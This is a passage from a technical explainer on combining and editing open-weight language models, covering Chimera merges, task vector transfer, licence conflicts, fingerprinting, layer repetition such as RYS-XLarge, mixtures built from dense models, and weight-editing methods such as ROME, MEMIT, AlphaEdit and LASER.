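TNG released a second version in July 2025, adding a newer DeepSeek model, R1-0528, as a third parent. *Release of DeepSeek-TNG R1T2 Chimera* (TNG Technology Consulting, 2025) describes the new version as clearly better than R1 on science and mathematics tests but not quite as good as R1-0528. It ran more than twice as fast as R1-0528 and, unlike the first version, used the reasoning tags consistently. The latest Chimera listed on TNG's *AI Research* page is an experimental storytelling model from November 2025. By December 2025, the Chimera models had processed over a trillion tokens, according to *TNG in the top 10 key open source LLM players*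 (TNG Technology Consulting, 2025).

These models were useful enough for many people to choose them, but neither of the first two was clearly more capable than its best parent. The second Chimera could beat R1 because DeepSeek had since trained a better reasoning model and released it for free. Klagges and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have done their work without DeepSeek's releases.

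Some merges of reasoning models beat their best parent. Lan and colleagues averaged the direct and reasoning versions of Qwen3. With a reasoning share of 0.8 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.7 for the 30-billion-parameter model, the merges were more accurate than the reasoning parent on the tests concerned and used fewer tokens. The researchers chose these shares after seeing results for many, so luck may account for part of the lead.

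Lan and colleagues suggest that Alibaba trained the reasoning model past the point where it did best on these tests, and that merging takes it part of the way back. If so, the merge recovers ability that Alibaba's training had already produced. Some merges also mixed the two parent models' formats and left stray reasoning tags in their answers, which lowered their creative writing scores.

### The parents must be close relatives

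The examples so far all involved models with recent common ancestors. Lin and colleagues tested how recent the ancestor has to be. They fine-tuned five checkpoints from the pretraining of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo family, each on the same 220,000 mathematics examples. Then they added the weight changes from each fine-tuning run to the other checkpoints. The table shows the final checkpoint's scores on school mathematics problems.

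| Fine-tuning change added to the final checkpoint | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 65.5% |
| From 300,000 steps into main pretraining | 19.6% |
| From 600,000 steps into main pretraining | 17.3% |
| From the end of main pretraining (929,000 steps) | 70.3% |
| From halfway through the short final stage | 77.1% |
| From the final checkpoint itself (ordinary fine-tuning) | 75.5% |

Adding the weight change from fine-tuning a nearby checkpoint worked as well as ordinary fine-tuning, but adding one from a distant checkpoint ruined the model. All five checkpoints came from a single training run, so a shared origin isn't enough for a weight change to transfer.

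The direction of transfer also mattered. The change from the middle of the final stage did not help the earlier checkpoint from the end of main pretraining, which scored 22.6% with it and 24.4% without it. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the same checkpoint to 60.4%. The researchers conclude that a base model must be fairly capable before it can use a transferred change, so a task vector seems to depend on the base model's abilities as well as add to them.

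Close variants of a model can share the results of distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher, as well as ordinary fine-tuning. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) describes distilling several versions of the 4-billion-weight Qwen3. Reusing the weight change from distilling the reasoning version on other versions worked as well as distilling them directly.

A new generation of models usually has a different architecture or a new pretraining run, and old task vectors then fit badly or not at all. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, tried to adapt a task vector to a wider model. They ran the same inputs through both models and looked for the rotation that best matched each layer's internal activity in one model to that in the other. With one such map for a layer's inputs (R_in) and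 one for its outputs (R_out), the adapted task vector is

t_new = R_out t_old R_inᵀ.

The rotation keeps the size of the change the same and redirects it to the corresponding features of the new model. They tested it on CLIP image models and eight tasks:

| Wider CLIP model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No change | 58.8% |
| Old task vector, padded with zeros to fit | 58.5% |
| Old task vector, rotated | 66.6% |
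| Ordinary fine-tuning | 90.4% |

The rotation recovered a quarter of the gain from fine-tuning, which is useful if fine-tuning is impossible but far from a full substitute. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) also reports a large gap between transferred and real fine-tuning, and narrows it by using gradients from a handful of examples. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) reports consistently better results than earlier methods on images and text, including transfers between models of different depths. At present, most of a task vector's benefit is lost when its model family is replaced, but old fine-tuning will stay useful for longer if this line of work succeeds.

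The free-riding argument therefore holds only in a narrow set of cases, where someone has already fine-tuned nearly the same base model for the skill and published the result. The next user then gets most of the skill for almost nothing. Otherwise, someone has to pay for training again.

### If developers stop publishing

Existing merges would survive, since open releases are permanent. How much future merging would suffer depends on what developers withhold.

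- A developer might publish only the finished assistant and keep the base private. Outsiders could still fine-tune the assistant and move those changes to its next version, as Lin and colleagues did with Turkish. But they couldn't isolate the developer's own post-training by subtraction, so the chat vector and the Llama transfers would be impossible. Valero and colleagues limited their study to model families with both versions public for this reason.
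- A developer might publish only the base. Outsiders would then have to do the post-training themselves or borrow an older version. In the Llama experiments, borrowing gave about the old model's level of ability.
- A developer might publish nothing new. Merging could still rearrange the last open generation, but those models would fall further behind as closed ones improved.

A developer can also delay releasing a model's weights, and until it does, nobody outside the company can merge the model. In November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot offered its new model Kimi K3.1 Pro first through its own paid service and promised to release the weights later, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted.

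Merging seems to give large developers little extra reason to stop publishing their models. Competitors can already host an unmodified open model and sell access to it, so merging adds only a little to what the developer gives away. Small fine-tuners have more to lose. Someone who pays for a good medical fine-tune and publishes it may find its skill in a popular merge a week later, and receive no payment and perhaps no credit.

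### When the parents' licences conflict

A merged model has at least two parents, and each may have its own licence. If two of those licences have different terms and each requires derivatives to carry its own, nobody can publish the merge without breaking one of them. A missing licence is also a problem, because the person merging doesn't know what the owner permits.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, studied 12,180 software projects, the 3,988 models behind them and 708 datasets. Of these, 35.4% declared no licence. They traced each project's chain of dependencies and found at least one licence conflict in 52% of the chains. They counted a conflict when something had a more permissive licence than the model, dataset or code it depended on.

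That definition is broad enough to include mismatches between MIT and Apache 2.0, two permissive licences with different terms on patents and attribution. The researchers reported 60 conflicts to the developers concerned, who had confirmed 11 by the time of writing. The 52% figure therefore probably overstates how many projects face a serious legal problem. The study also covers AI software in general and doesn't measure merges separately. Merging could easily make conflicts more common, since each extra parent model brings in another chain of licences.

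Half of the licence discussions that Wang and colleagues found on model pages were still open after two years. TNG was in an easier position than most because both models it merged came from one developer, and it could release its second Chimera under the MIT licence.

### Tracing the parents of a merged model

An owner can enforce a licence only after finding out that someone used the model. Fingerprinting methods try to detect this use from a suspect model's weights or behaviour, even after other people have fine-tuned, compressed or merged the original.

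*AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares how two models shift their attention when a single word in a sentence changes, and scores their similarity. The score is close to 1 for related models and, in the main test, below 0.22 for unrelated families. A merge of three 7-billion-weight models scored at least 0.95 with each parent. A model trained on the outputs of three others with different architectures scored 0.996 with the one whose architecture it shared and about 0.79 with the other two.

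For ordinary weight merging, the simpler method of comparing the weights directly did even better, scoring at least 0.998 for all three parents. It failed for the parents with different architectures, where it scored 0.02 or less.

These numbers show which family a merge belongs to, but they are weaker evidence of which members went into it. Fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 scored 0.986 or higher against the original, even after training on hundreds of billions of tokens, so two fine-tunes of one base may look much alike even if no one has merged them. The scores may be enough for the company that made the base model to show that a merge derives from it, but they would be less help to the owner of a small fine-tune trying to prove that a merge contained it.

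AttnDiff also needs access to the suspect model's internal activity. An owner can get this from a published model file, but if a company offers a merged model only through a website, the owner needs the company's cooperation or a court order.

Other researchers have proposed protecting a model before release, so that it works normally by itself but gives a poor result when someone merges it. This could protect only future releases, and it would also block merges that the owner might welcome. People could still train another model on the protected model's answers, although they would have to pay for that training.

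## Can a stronger model be built by repeating layers or assembling experts?

Averaging models or adding task vectors produces a model with the same shape as its parents. Repeating layers or assembling experts produces a model with more weights than any of its parents, but the larger model is not necessarily more capable.

### Why a transformer tolerates repeated layers

A language model keeps a running list of numbers for each token, usually several thousand of them, and every layer adds something to the list. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, build their method on this structure. In simplified form, a layer computes

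h_after = h_before + F(h_before),

where h is the list and F(h) is the change that the layer works out from it.

Each layer adds to the list instead of replacing it, so all the layers work with the same kind of input. The list that leaves layer 30 is only modestly different from the one that entered it. If someone feeds it back into layer 25, that layer gets something fairly similar to its usual input. Layers in most current models also rescale the list before using it, so it matters less that its numbers have grown since layer 25.

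Here is how the layers run in a small model and in two stacked versions of it:

| Model | Order of the layers |
|---|---|
| Original, 8 layers | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 |
| Layers 3 to 5 repeated, 11 layers | 1 2 3 4 5, then 3 4 5 6 7 8 |
| Parents A and B interleaved, 12 layers | A1 A2 A3 A4, then B3 B4 B5 B6, then A5 A6 A7 A8 |

In the second row, layer 3 runs once on the output of layer 2, as it did in training, and once on the output of layer 5, which it never received in training.

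Layers near the two ends tolerate this less well. Ng (2026), in *LLM Neuroanatomy*, suggests that the first layers translate text into an internal format, the middle layers do most of the reasoning, and the last layers translate the result back into tokens. Ng later compared the lists inside Qwen3.5-27B for four sentences: a scientific fact and a line of poetry, each in English and Chinese. In the middle of the model, each sentence was closer to its translation than to the other sentence in the same language. This fits the hypothesis, though four sentences are a very small sample.

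This explains why a stacked model can still produce sensible text. It doesn't explain why the model should get better.

### Goliath, the Llama 3 self-merge and SOLAR

In November 2023 a Hugging Face user called Alpindale released Goliath-120B, made from two fine-tuned versions of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2. It runs the first 16 layers of one parent, then goes back to layer 8 of the other, and keeps alternating in overlapping blocks through to the end. Each parent has 80 layers, and Goliath has 137. Ng found it decent but not a breakthrough, and was more surprised that it worked at all.

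Developers can also enlarge a single model by repeating its own layers. In 2024, Maxime Labonne made a 120-billion-weight version of Llama 3 70B Instruct by stacking seven overlapping blocks of 20 layers, and recommended it for creative writing. Both models' reputations rested largely on users' impressions, which are weak evidence of general ability.

The South Korean company Upstage built SOLAR 10.7B, released in December 2023, by stacking layers and then training the result. It took two copies of the 32-layer Mistral 7B, removed the last eight layers from one and the first eight from the other, and joined them into a 48-layer model. This model did worse than the original, but with continued pretraining its performance recovered quickly and then exceeded the original's. Upstage called the method depth up-scaling. The copied layers gave training a good starting point, but the improvement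 came from the training.

*From Growing to Looping* (2026) also suggests that training matters. It reports that repeating middle blocks consistently helped models that had been made deeper partway through training. Unlike ordinary models, these had already learned to use similar layers one after another.

### Seven repeated layers and first place

The best-known result without any further training is Ng's. In 2024 Ng wanted to find out which layers of Qwen2-72B, an 80-layer model from Alibaba, were worth repeating. There are 3,240 ways to choose a block of neighbouring layers, so each test had to be short. Ng used two sets of 16 questions:

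- Arithmetic that the model had to answer at once, without working, such as the cube root of a 14-digit number. Nearly correct answers earned partial credit.
- Scenarios from EQ-Bench, in which the model reads about a social situation and predicts how strongly someone would feel certain emotions.

The search ran on two gaming graphics cards. The best choice was to run layers 45 to 51 twice, which increased the model's size from 72 to 78 billion weights. Ng applied the same change to a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-72B and submitted the result, RYS-XLarge ("repeat yourself"), to the Open LLM Leaderboard, where it took first place.

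Ng lists the gains as relative percentages, such as 17.72% on MuSR, a test of reasoning over long stories. In points they are smaller:

| Leaderboard test | Score with repeated layers | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 79.96 | −1.7 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 58.77 | +1.4 |
| MATH, hardest level | 38.97 | +2.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 17.90 | +0.5 |
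| MuSR (long stories) | 23.72 | +3.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 49.20 | +0.2 |
| Average | 44.75 | +1.1 |

This is better evidence than most leaderboard results for merged models, because Ng never used the leaderboard's tests in the search. Repeating a block chosen using tests of arithmetic and emotions improved scores on five of six unrelated tests. But the average rose by only 1.1 points, and about half of that came from MuSR. The first-place ranking is due more to the fine-tuned model that Ng started from, which already averaged about 43.6, than to the repeated block.

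Other people then fine-tuned RYS-XLarge, and by early 2026 its descendants held the top four places on the leaderboard. The best averaged 52.08, so the later training added as much as seven points, more than six times the gain from repeating layers. However, Ng suspects that some leaderboard entries were trained on the test questions.

### The search on Qwen3.5-27B

Ng's follow-up, *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026), tests whether Qwen2-72B was a special case, using Qwen3.5-27B, a newer model with 64 layers. As well as single blocks, Ng tried combinations of blocks with a beam search, which starts from the best single blocks, extends each with every possible second block, keeps the best 24 results, and repeats. Ng built and measured all 3,024 resulting candidates. Ng then trained a statistical model on the measurements, used it to rank two million more candidates using little compute, and measured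 the top 100.

Finally, Ng scored 397 of the best candidates from all the searches on larger sets of 120 arithmetic questions and 139 EQ-Bench scenarios. Both scores run from 0 to 1. Four candidates gave the best trade-off between size and score.

| Layers repeated | Increase in size | Gain in arithmetic | Gain on EQ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1.56% | +0.0179 | +0.0945 |
| 31 to 33 | 4.69% | +0.0207 | +0.0972 |
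| 30 to 34 | 7.81% | +0.0279 | +0.0979 |
| 26 to 33 | 12.5% | +0.0279 | +0.1009 |

One extra layer gave 94% of the EQ-Bench gain from eight. None of the elaborate combinations made the list.

The gains measured on the small question sets were also inflated. In the search, the best single block gained 0.21 (both scores added together) and the best combination gained 0.24. On the larger sets, the highest total gain was 0.1288, so both candidates lost more than a third of their apparent gain. One would expect such a drop after picking the best of thousands of candidates on 32 questions.

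The two sets also give different results for layer 33. In a separate search, Ng repeated each layer on its own up to eight times, and no version gained more than 0.0131 on the 16 scenarios. On the 139 scenarios, repeating layer 33 once gained 0.0945, so at least one of these numbers must be a poor estimate of the true effect.

The final figures may still be somewhat too high, because Ng chose the best four of 397 using the same questions that produced the reported gains. All four include layer 33 and gain about the same amount on EQ-Bench, so the gain is probably not pure luck. But EQ-Bench asks for a few numbers, so a model could improve its score by using the scale differently, without understanding people any better. The arithmetic gain is small, and the questions cover only multiplication, square roots and cube roots. The model also has to answer without written working, which people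 normally allow on hard problems. An extra pass through a layer might help much less when the model can write out its reasoning.

The results also count against part of Ng's theory. In Qwen2-72B, repeating one layer almost never helped, and Ng concluded that layers form circuits that work only as a whole. But in Qwen3.5-27B, the most efficient change was repeating a single layer. Layers may still form circuits, but a gain from repeating a block is weak evidence that the block is a circuit.

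### What other people found

Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, independently studied the same idea before Ng published. They repeated single layers in four Pythia models (an older research family) of 70 million to 1 billion weights, and tested them on ten sets of language puzzles. A single repeat of one of the earliest layers raised scores by an average of 8.8% in relative terms. Repeating middle layers had mixed effects, and repeating late layers tended to lower scores. In brief tests on Llama 3.1 8B, repeating the first layer raised scores by 6.8%.

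This supports the claim that repeating a layer can help, but contradicts Ng about which layer to repeat. In Ng's searches, repeating the earliest layers made the model worse. Eyal and colleagues studied mostly tiny models, and several of their puzzle sets had fewer than 100 questions. On one of these sets, the 160-million-weight model's score rose from 0.25 to 0.34, which is about eight more correct answers.

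Two hobbyists got results closer to Ng's. *One Layer, +12%*, from Austin's Nerdy Things, reports a test of all 666 possible blocks in Qwen3-4B on Ng's original 32 questions. Repeating layer 21 raised the combined score by 11.9%. But the test used the same 32 questions to choose the layer and to measure the gain, and only 14 of 35 single-layer repeats helped. A post on the forum Hacker News, *Duplicate 3 layers in a 24B LLM, logical deduction .22→.76. No training*, reports a much larger effect in Devstral, a coding model. Correct answers rose from 11 to 38 out of 50, which is far too big a jump to be chance. But the original score was surprisingly low for a model of that size, so the repeated layers may have fixed a problem with how it gave its answers.

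In more systematic tests, plain repetition hurt performance. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, ran every possible block of Gemma 2 2B three times and tested each version on WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to. Every version scored below the original's 68.75%, and some scored close to chance.

Chen and colleagues explain why. Running a block twice adds roughly two helpings of its usual change to the running list, but the later layers have only ever worked with one. The remedy is to take smaller steps. With K passes through a block g, each pass moves the list only 1/K of the way towards the block's output:

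h_next = (1 − 1/K) h + (1/K) g(h).

With two passes, the first pass adds half the usual change. The second recalculates the change from the updated list and adds half of that, so the total is about the same size as before. In practice, Chen and colleagues also mix in some of the block's ordinary output.

They tried this on seven model families. Across 45 combinations of model and test, scores rose by more than 0.3 points in 27, barely changed in 12 and fell in six. The largest gain they highlight was 2.64 points on MMLU-Pro, for Qwen3-4B. The most reliable evidence comes from Qwen3-30B, for which they fixed the layers and settings in advance. Its accuracy rose on all eight tests, by 0.2 to 1.1 points. Lys and colleagues also got better results when they averaged the passes, but most of the gains were smaller than the margin of error.

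In a mixture-of-experts model, the router receives a slightly different list on the second pass through a block and may select different experts. In Moonlight, a 16-billion-weight mixture, repeating the block as a whole lowered the score on a science test by 1.45 points, while repeating each layer separately, with the same experts each time, raised it by 0.51. Many of the largest open-weight models are mixtures, so Ng's simple recipe may not work on them.

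Together, these studies make it plausible that repeating a carefully chosen block of layers gives a small gain. They differ on where in the model that block is, and the largest reported gains come from the smallest tests.

### What extra layers cost

A copied layer contains the same numbers as the original, so a self-merge can't contain a fact that the original model didn't store. At most, it makes better use of the stored information. The 120-billion-weight version of Llama 3 therefore has the knowledge of a 70-billion-weight model. Goliath is slightly different because it combines two models with different fine-tuning.

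Repeating m of a model's N layers once multiplies the computation per token by about (N + m)/N. That ratio is 1.02 for Ng's single layer, 1.09 for RYS-XLarge and 1.75 for the Llama 3 self-merge. Memory is less of a problem, because software can run the same stored layer twice instead of loading a copy. The model then needs extra memory only for the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results from earlier tokens.

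It isn't enough, then, for a stacked model to beat the original. It should also beat whatever else the user could do with the extra computing. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, made this comparison with Qwen3-8B, using the small-step method and repeating a quarter of the layers:

| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 89.4% | 76.0% |
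| Qwen3-8B, layers repeated | 91.4% | 76.6% |

Neither gain was statistically significant. In a separate comparison, the ordinary Qwen3-14B took about 1.3 times as long as the repeated model and scored 80.2% on the harder test. Someone with enough memory for the larger model would do better to use it.

Sukthanker and Cameron also trained models with the repeats in place, alongside identical models without them. The repeats raised the average score of a model with 0.8 billion weights from 44.2% to 48.3%, but didn't help models with 4 or 9 billion. Many of the small model's answers ran out of space before reaching a conclusion. A rule that cut the reasoning short in time to write an answer produced a larger gain, raising the small model without repeats from 44% to 54%. When the rule was applied to both versions, the one with repeats was still about two points ahead. Repeating layers makes most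 sense on a phone or other small device that can't hold a bigger model. But repeating a single layer, as Ng did, adds only 2% more computation, so even a slight improvement would be worth having.

### Assembling a mixture from dense models

Expert assembly does add knowledge from other models. The Chimera models combined parts of parents that were already mixtures of experts, but people can also build a mixture from dense models, which use all their weights for every token. These dense models are normally fine-tuned versions of one base model, for example one for code, one for mathematics and two for conversation.

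A common recipe, which the toolkit mergekit supports, has four steps:

1. Choose one parent and copy its attention layers, which move information between tokens, along with everything else the experts will share.
2. Take the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each token separately, from every parent. These become the experts.
3. Write a few typical prompts for each expert, such as "solve this equation", and run them through the base model. Record the running list at every layer.
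4. Use the average list for each expert's prompts as that expert's row in the router.

When the finished model processes a token, the router scores each expert by taking the dot product of the token's current list and that expert's row. A high score means the token resembles the expert's prompts. The model runs the two experts with the highest scores and blends their outputs, giving more weight to the higher score. With the usual formula, scores of 2 and 1 give shares of 73% and 27%.

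This process requires no training and avoids one weakness of averaging, because each expert keeps its feed-forward changes at full strength. But three of the four parent models lose whatever they learned in their attention layers. The router is also crude, because it measures whether a token resembles some prompts, not which expert would handle it best. A coding question in Japanese might go to the coding expert, the Japanese expert, or both.

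In Mistral 7B, the feed-forward parts hold about 5.6 billion of the 7.2 billion weights, so a mixture of four fine-tuned versions has about 24 billion weights. All of them must be in memory, although the mixture uses only about 13 billion for each token. That is still nearly twice as much computing per token as one parent needs. The experts also contain much of the same knowledge because they share a base model. Most of the evidence for these mixtures comes from leaderboard scores, so it is hard to say whether they perform better than sending each request to the best parent.

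There are better measurements of mixtures that were trained after being assembled. In Branch-Train-MiX (2024), researchers at Meta trained copies of Llama 2 7B separately on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. They used the copies' feed-forward layers as experts, averaged the attention layers, and then trained the whole mixture so the router could learn which expert to use. They reported a better balance of accuracy and training compute than the alternatives they tried, including further training of a single dense model.

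FlexOlmo (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, comes closer to assembly without training. Each contributor trains an expert on private data next to a frozen copy of a shared public model. The router's row for that expert starts from a summary of the contributor's documents. This trains each expert to work with the public model, so the developers can combine the experts later without training them together. The combined model scored 41% higher than the public model in relative terms, averaged over 31 tasks, and about 10% higher than earlier merging methods. Contributors still had to train every expert with the later combination in mind, so the method can't use most of the fine-tuned models already on Hugging Face.

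## What can be changed by editing the weights of a single model?

A direct weight edit changes one or a few of a model's matrices and leaves the rest unchanged. People have used such edits to change individual facts, raise scores on particular tasks, and alter how a model tends to behave. The edits work much better for some of these purposes than for others.

### How a small added matrix changes chosen outputs

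A weight matrix W turns an input x, which is a list of numbers, into an output Wx. Adding a second matrix Δ changes the output to Wx + Δx. The simplest useful Δ is a column of numbers u multiplied by a row r, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix. In that case

Δx = u (r·x).

The change to the output always points in the direction u, and the dot product r·x sets its size. If x is perpendicular to r, the output doesn't change. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, u and r together contain 8,192 numbers, while the matrix has almost 17 million.

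Suppose a layer receives the input (1, 0) when the text mentions the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, and the rows of W are (2, 0) and (0, 3). The output is (2, 0), which represents "Seattle" in later layers. If (0, 2) represents "Paris", the output has to change by u = (−2, 2). With r = (1, 0), adding urᵀ to W gives the rows (0, 0) and (2, 3), so the layer now outputs (0, 2) for the Space Needle. An input of (0, 1) gives the same output as before. But the output for another Seattle landmark with the input (0.6, 0.8) changes by 60% of u, so the model may place that landmark in Paris too.

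A different row, r = (1, −0.75), avoids this. Its dot product with the Space Needle's input is still 1, but its dot product with the other landmark's input is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. However, the input (0, 1), which the edit didn't affect before, now gets −75% of the change. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so there is more room to avoid affecting other inputs. The main editing methods differ mostly in how they do this.

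### ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit

The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls facts. They gave it 1,000 factual statements to complete, added noise to the tokens that named the subject, and then restored the model's internal numbers to their original values one position at a time. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single list of numbers in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Further tests pointed to the feed-forward parts of the middle layers.

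ROME treats one feed-forward matrix there as a memory that returns a stored value when it receives a subject's key:

1. Run the model on 50 short texts that end with the subject, and average the matrix's inputs. This is the key, k.
2. Use gradient descent to find an output, v, that makes the model give the new answer. A second term in the loss discourages changes to what the model says the subject is.
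3. Add a rank-one matrix that makes the key return the new value:

W_new = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

The matrix C summarises the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying by its inverse tilts the row away from the directions most common in ordinary text, as with the row (1, −0.75) in the example.

MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced, inserts many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. If the columns of K are the new keys and the columns of R are the changes their outputs need, the update to one layer is

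Δ = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹.

ROME forces its one new fact to fit exactly, while MEMIT finds the best compromise between the new facts and the old ones.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the compromise with *AlphaEdit*. They collected keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, found the directions that those keys don't use, and restricted every edit to them. If those directions were completely unused, the layer's output for the sampled facts would stay the same however large the edit was. But almost no direction is completely unused, so the method accepts any direction whose measured use falls below a small threshold, which makes the protection approximate.

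These methods are not entirely training-free. A formula gives the new weights, but finding the target value takes gradient descent, with up to 25 steps per fact for MEMIT according to *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024). The descent adjusts one list of numbers instead of the model's weights, so a single edit takes seconds. Large batches save no time over ordinary fine-tuning. Inserting 10,000 facts into the 6-billion-weight GPT-J took MEMIT 7.4 hours and ROME 12.3, while fine-tuning took about 29 minutes. But the fine-tuned model could no longer write properly, and Meng and colleagues note that MEMIT would be faster if it searched for the target values in parallel.

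### How often a factual edit works

The usual test, CounterFact, measures whether a method can insert false statements into a model. An edit succeeds if the model then gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. The test also checks whether the edit holds when the prompt is reworded, and whether facts about similar subjects stay the same.

| Method, model and edits | New answer preferred | Reworded prompts | Similar subjects, before and after |
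|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-J, one edit at a time | 99.9% | 99.1% | 83.0% → 78.9% |
| ROME, GPT-J, 10,000 in sequence | 50.2% | 50.4% | 83.5% → 50.2% |
| MEMIT, GPT-J, 10,000 at once | 98.9% | 88.6% | 83.5% → 73.7% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3 8B, 2,000 in batches of 100 | 65.7% | 64.7% | 89.5% → 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B, 2,000 in batches of 100 | 98.9% | 94.2% | 89.5% → 67.9% |

A successful edit affects more than the sentence used to make it. After Meng and colleagues used ROME to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model generated made-up details that fit the new fact, such as that Curie had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. But edits work in only one direction, so "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" and "the CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits.

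It is easier for a model to prefer an answer than to give it. Many studies also use teacher forcing, where the model predicts each token of the answer after seeing the correct tokens before it, so one mistake can't lead to another. These studies then ignore anything the model would have written after the answer. Yang, Sun and colleagues repeated the tests without this help in *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), using questions the models had originally got wrong. With Llama 2, six methods averaged 38.5%, compared with about 96% under the usual rules.

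That average understates how well ROME and MEMIT work, because it includes two methods that store facts in added modules and scored 1.2% and 21.6%. ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%, rising to 69.1% and 64.9% with Llama 3 8B. A simple fine-tuning method scored 61.1%, and 56.0% with Llama 3 8B. A single direct edit therefore works somewhat more than half the time, about as often as light fine-tuning.

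Many of the failures came after the right answer, as edited models often repeated it or added something false. In one comparison on Llama 3, ROME scored 78.3% when the researchers cut the output to the length of the correct answer, and 55.6% when the model generated text until it stopped on its own. The problem seems to persist in newer work, since *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) also describes methods that do well with teacher forcing and much worse when the model writes freely. Even a correct answer doesn't prove that the new knowledge has replaced the old inside the model, because the standard tests look only at the text it produces, as *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) points out.

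### Damage after many edits

Someone who maintains a model would need to keep correcting it, but the early methods fail under repeated edits. After Yang and colleagues used ROME or MEMIT to make 1,000 edits one after another, none of the three models they tested answered more than 0.2% of the edited questions correctly, and the models failed almost every unrelated question. MEMIT scored higher with all 1,000 edits in one batch, but still below 30%.

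The damage from successive edits builds up slowly and then accelerates. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found this pattern in older models, and *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) found it in Llama 3. Llama 3 retained both its MEMIT edits and its general abilities through about 1,000 edits, but had lost almost all of both by 2,000. The collapse coincided with damage to the largest singular components of the edited matrices, where general abilities seem to be concentrated.

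AlphaEdit keeps working through more edits. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed its success rate of about 99% on Llama 3 after 2,000 edits. The study also confirmed that accuracy on similar subjects falls by about 20 points, even though the method is designed to leave other knowledge unchanged. This is probably because AlphaEdit protects only keys like those in the Wikipedia sample. Accuracy did not fall on a different benchmark of questions about unrelated subjects.

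The method also doesn't work on every model. It succeeded on 99.8% of edits with Qwen2.5 3B but only 48.9% with Phi-3 and 45.3% with Gemma 2, no better than a coin toss. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the models' designs are the cause. Gemma 2, for example, rescales the output of each feed-forward part before adding it to the running list, so the change may be larger or smaller than the formula assumes.

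After 5,000 edits, AlphaEdit's success rate fell to about 49% on all four models that Suresh and Hariharan tested. After 10,000, it was back to 97.8% on GPT-J and 69.4% on Llama 3 8B. This recovery is odd enough that the test itself may be at fault, and Suresh and Hariharan leave that possibility open for GPT-J. Llama 3 8B's loss of general ability is easier to interpret. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 over the 10,000 edits, and it became worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones that only sound sensitive. The edited models' writing was also incoherent, but the researchers couldn't determine whether the edits or faulty software caused this.

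Several 2026 papers claim that models can withstand far more edits. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports that AlphaEdit, MEMIT and two related methods lost nearly all general language ability within about 4,000 edits, while its own method kept most of it through 20,877. This is a worse result for AlphaEdit than the gradual decline Suresh and Hariharan found. *HiEdit* (2026) reports strong general performance after 20,000 edits, and *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) finds that methods which normalize their updates mostly avoid collapse. The first two papers measured general ability on GLUE-style tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. A model could pass these and still write badly, so it is too early to say that thousands of edits are safe.

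### Improving skills by deleting small components

If the largest singular components hold most of a model's general ability, some of the small ones may be dispensable. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) found in *The Truth is in There* that deleting them can even help. Their method, LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), keeps only the k largest singular components of a matrix. For each task, they try different matrices, layers and values of k on a fifth of the labelled examples, then report the best combination's score on the rest. The best results usually came from reducing feed-forward matrices in late layers, while reducing those in early layers tended to do harm.

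| Test | GPT-J | With LASER | Llama 2 7B | With LASER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (recalling facts) | 13.1% | 24.0% | 35.6% | 37.6% |
| WikidataQA (recalling facts) | 51.8% | 65.9% | 59.5% | 62.0% |
| HotPotQA (harder questions) | 19.6% | 19.5% | 16.5% | 17.2% |
| Gender from a short biography | 70.9% | 97.5% | 75.5% | 88.4% |
| Epistemic reasoning | 37.1% | 38.3% | 44.8% | 63.4% |

The gains in factual recall came mainly from facts that appeared rarely in GPT-J's training data. Before the edit, the model often answered questions about these facts with a common word like "the". Sharma and colleagues suggest that the small components held wrong answers that outweighed the right one. Llama 2, which was already the better model, gained only 2.0 and 2.5 points.

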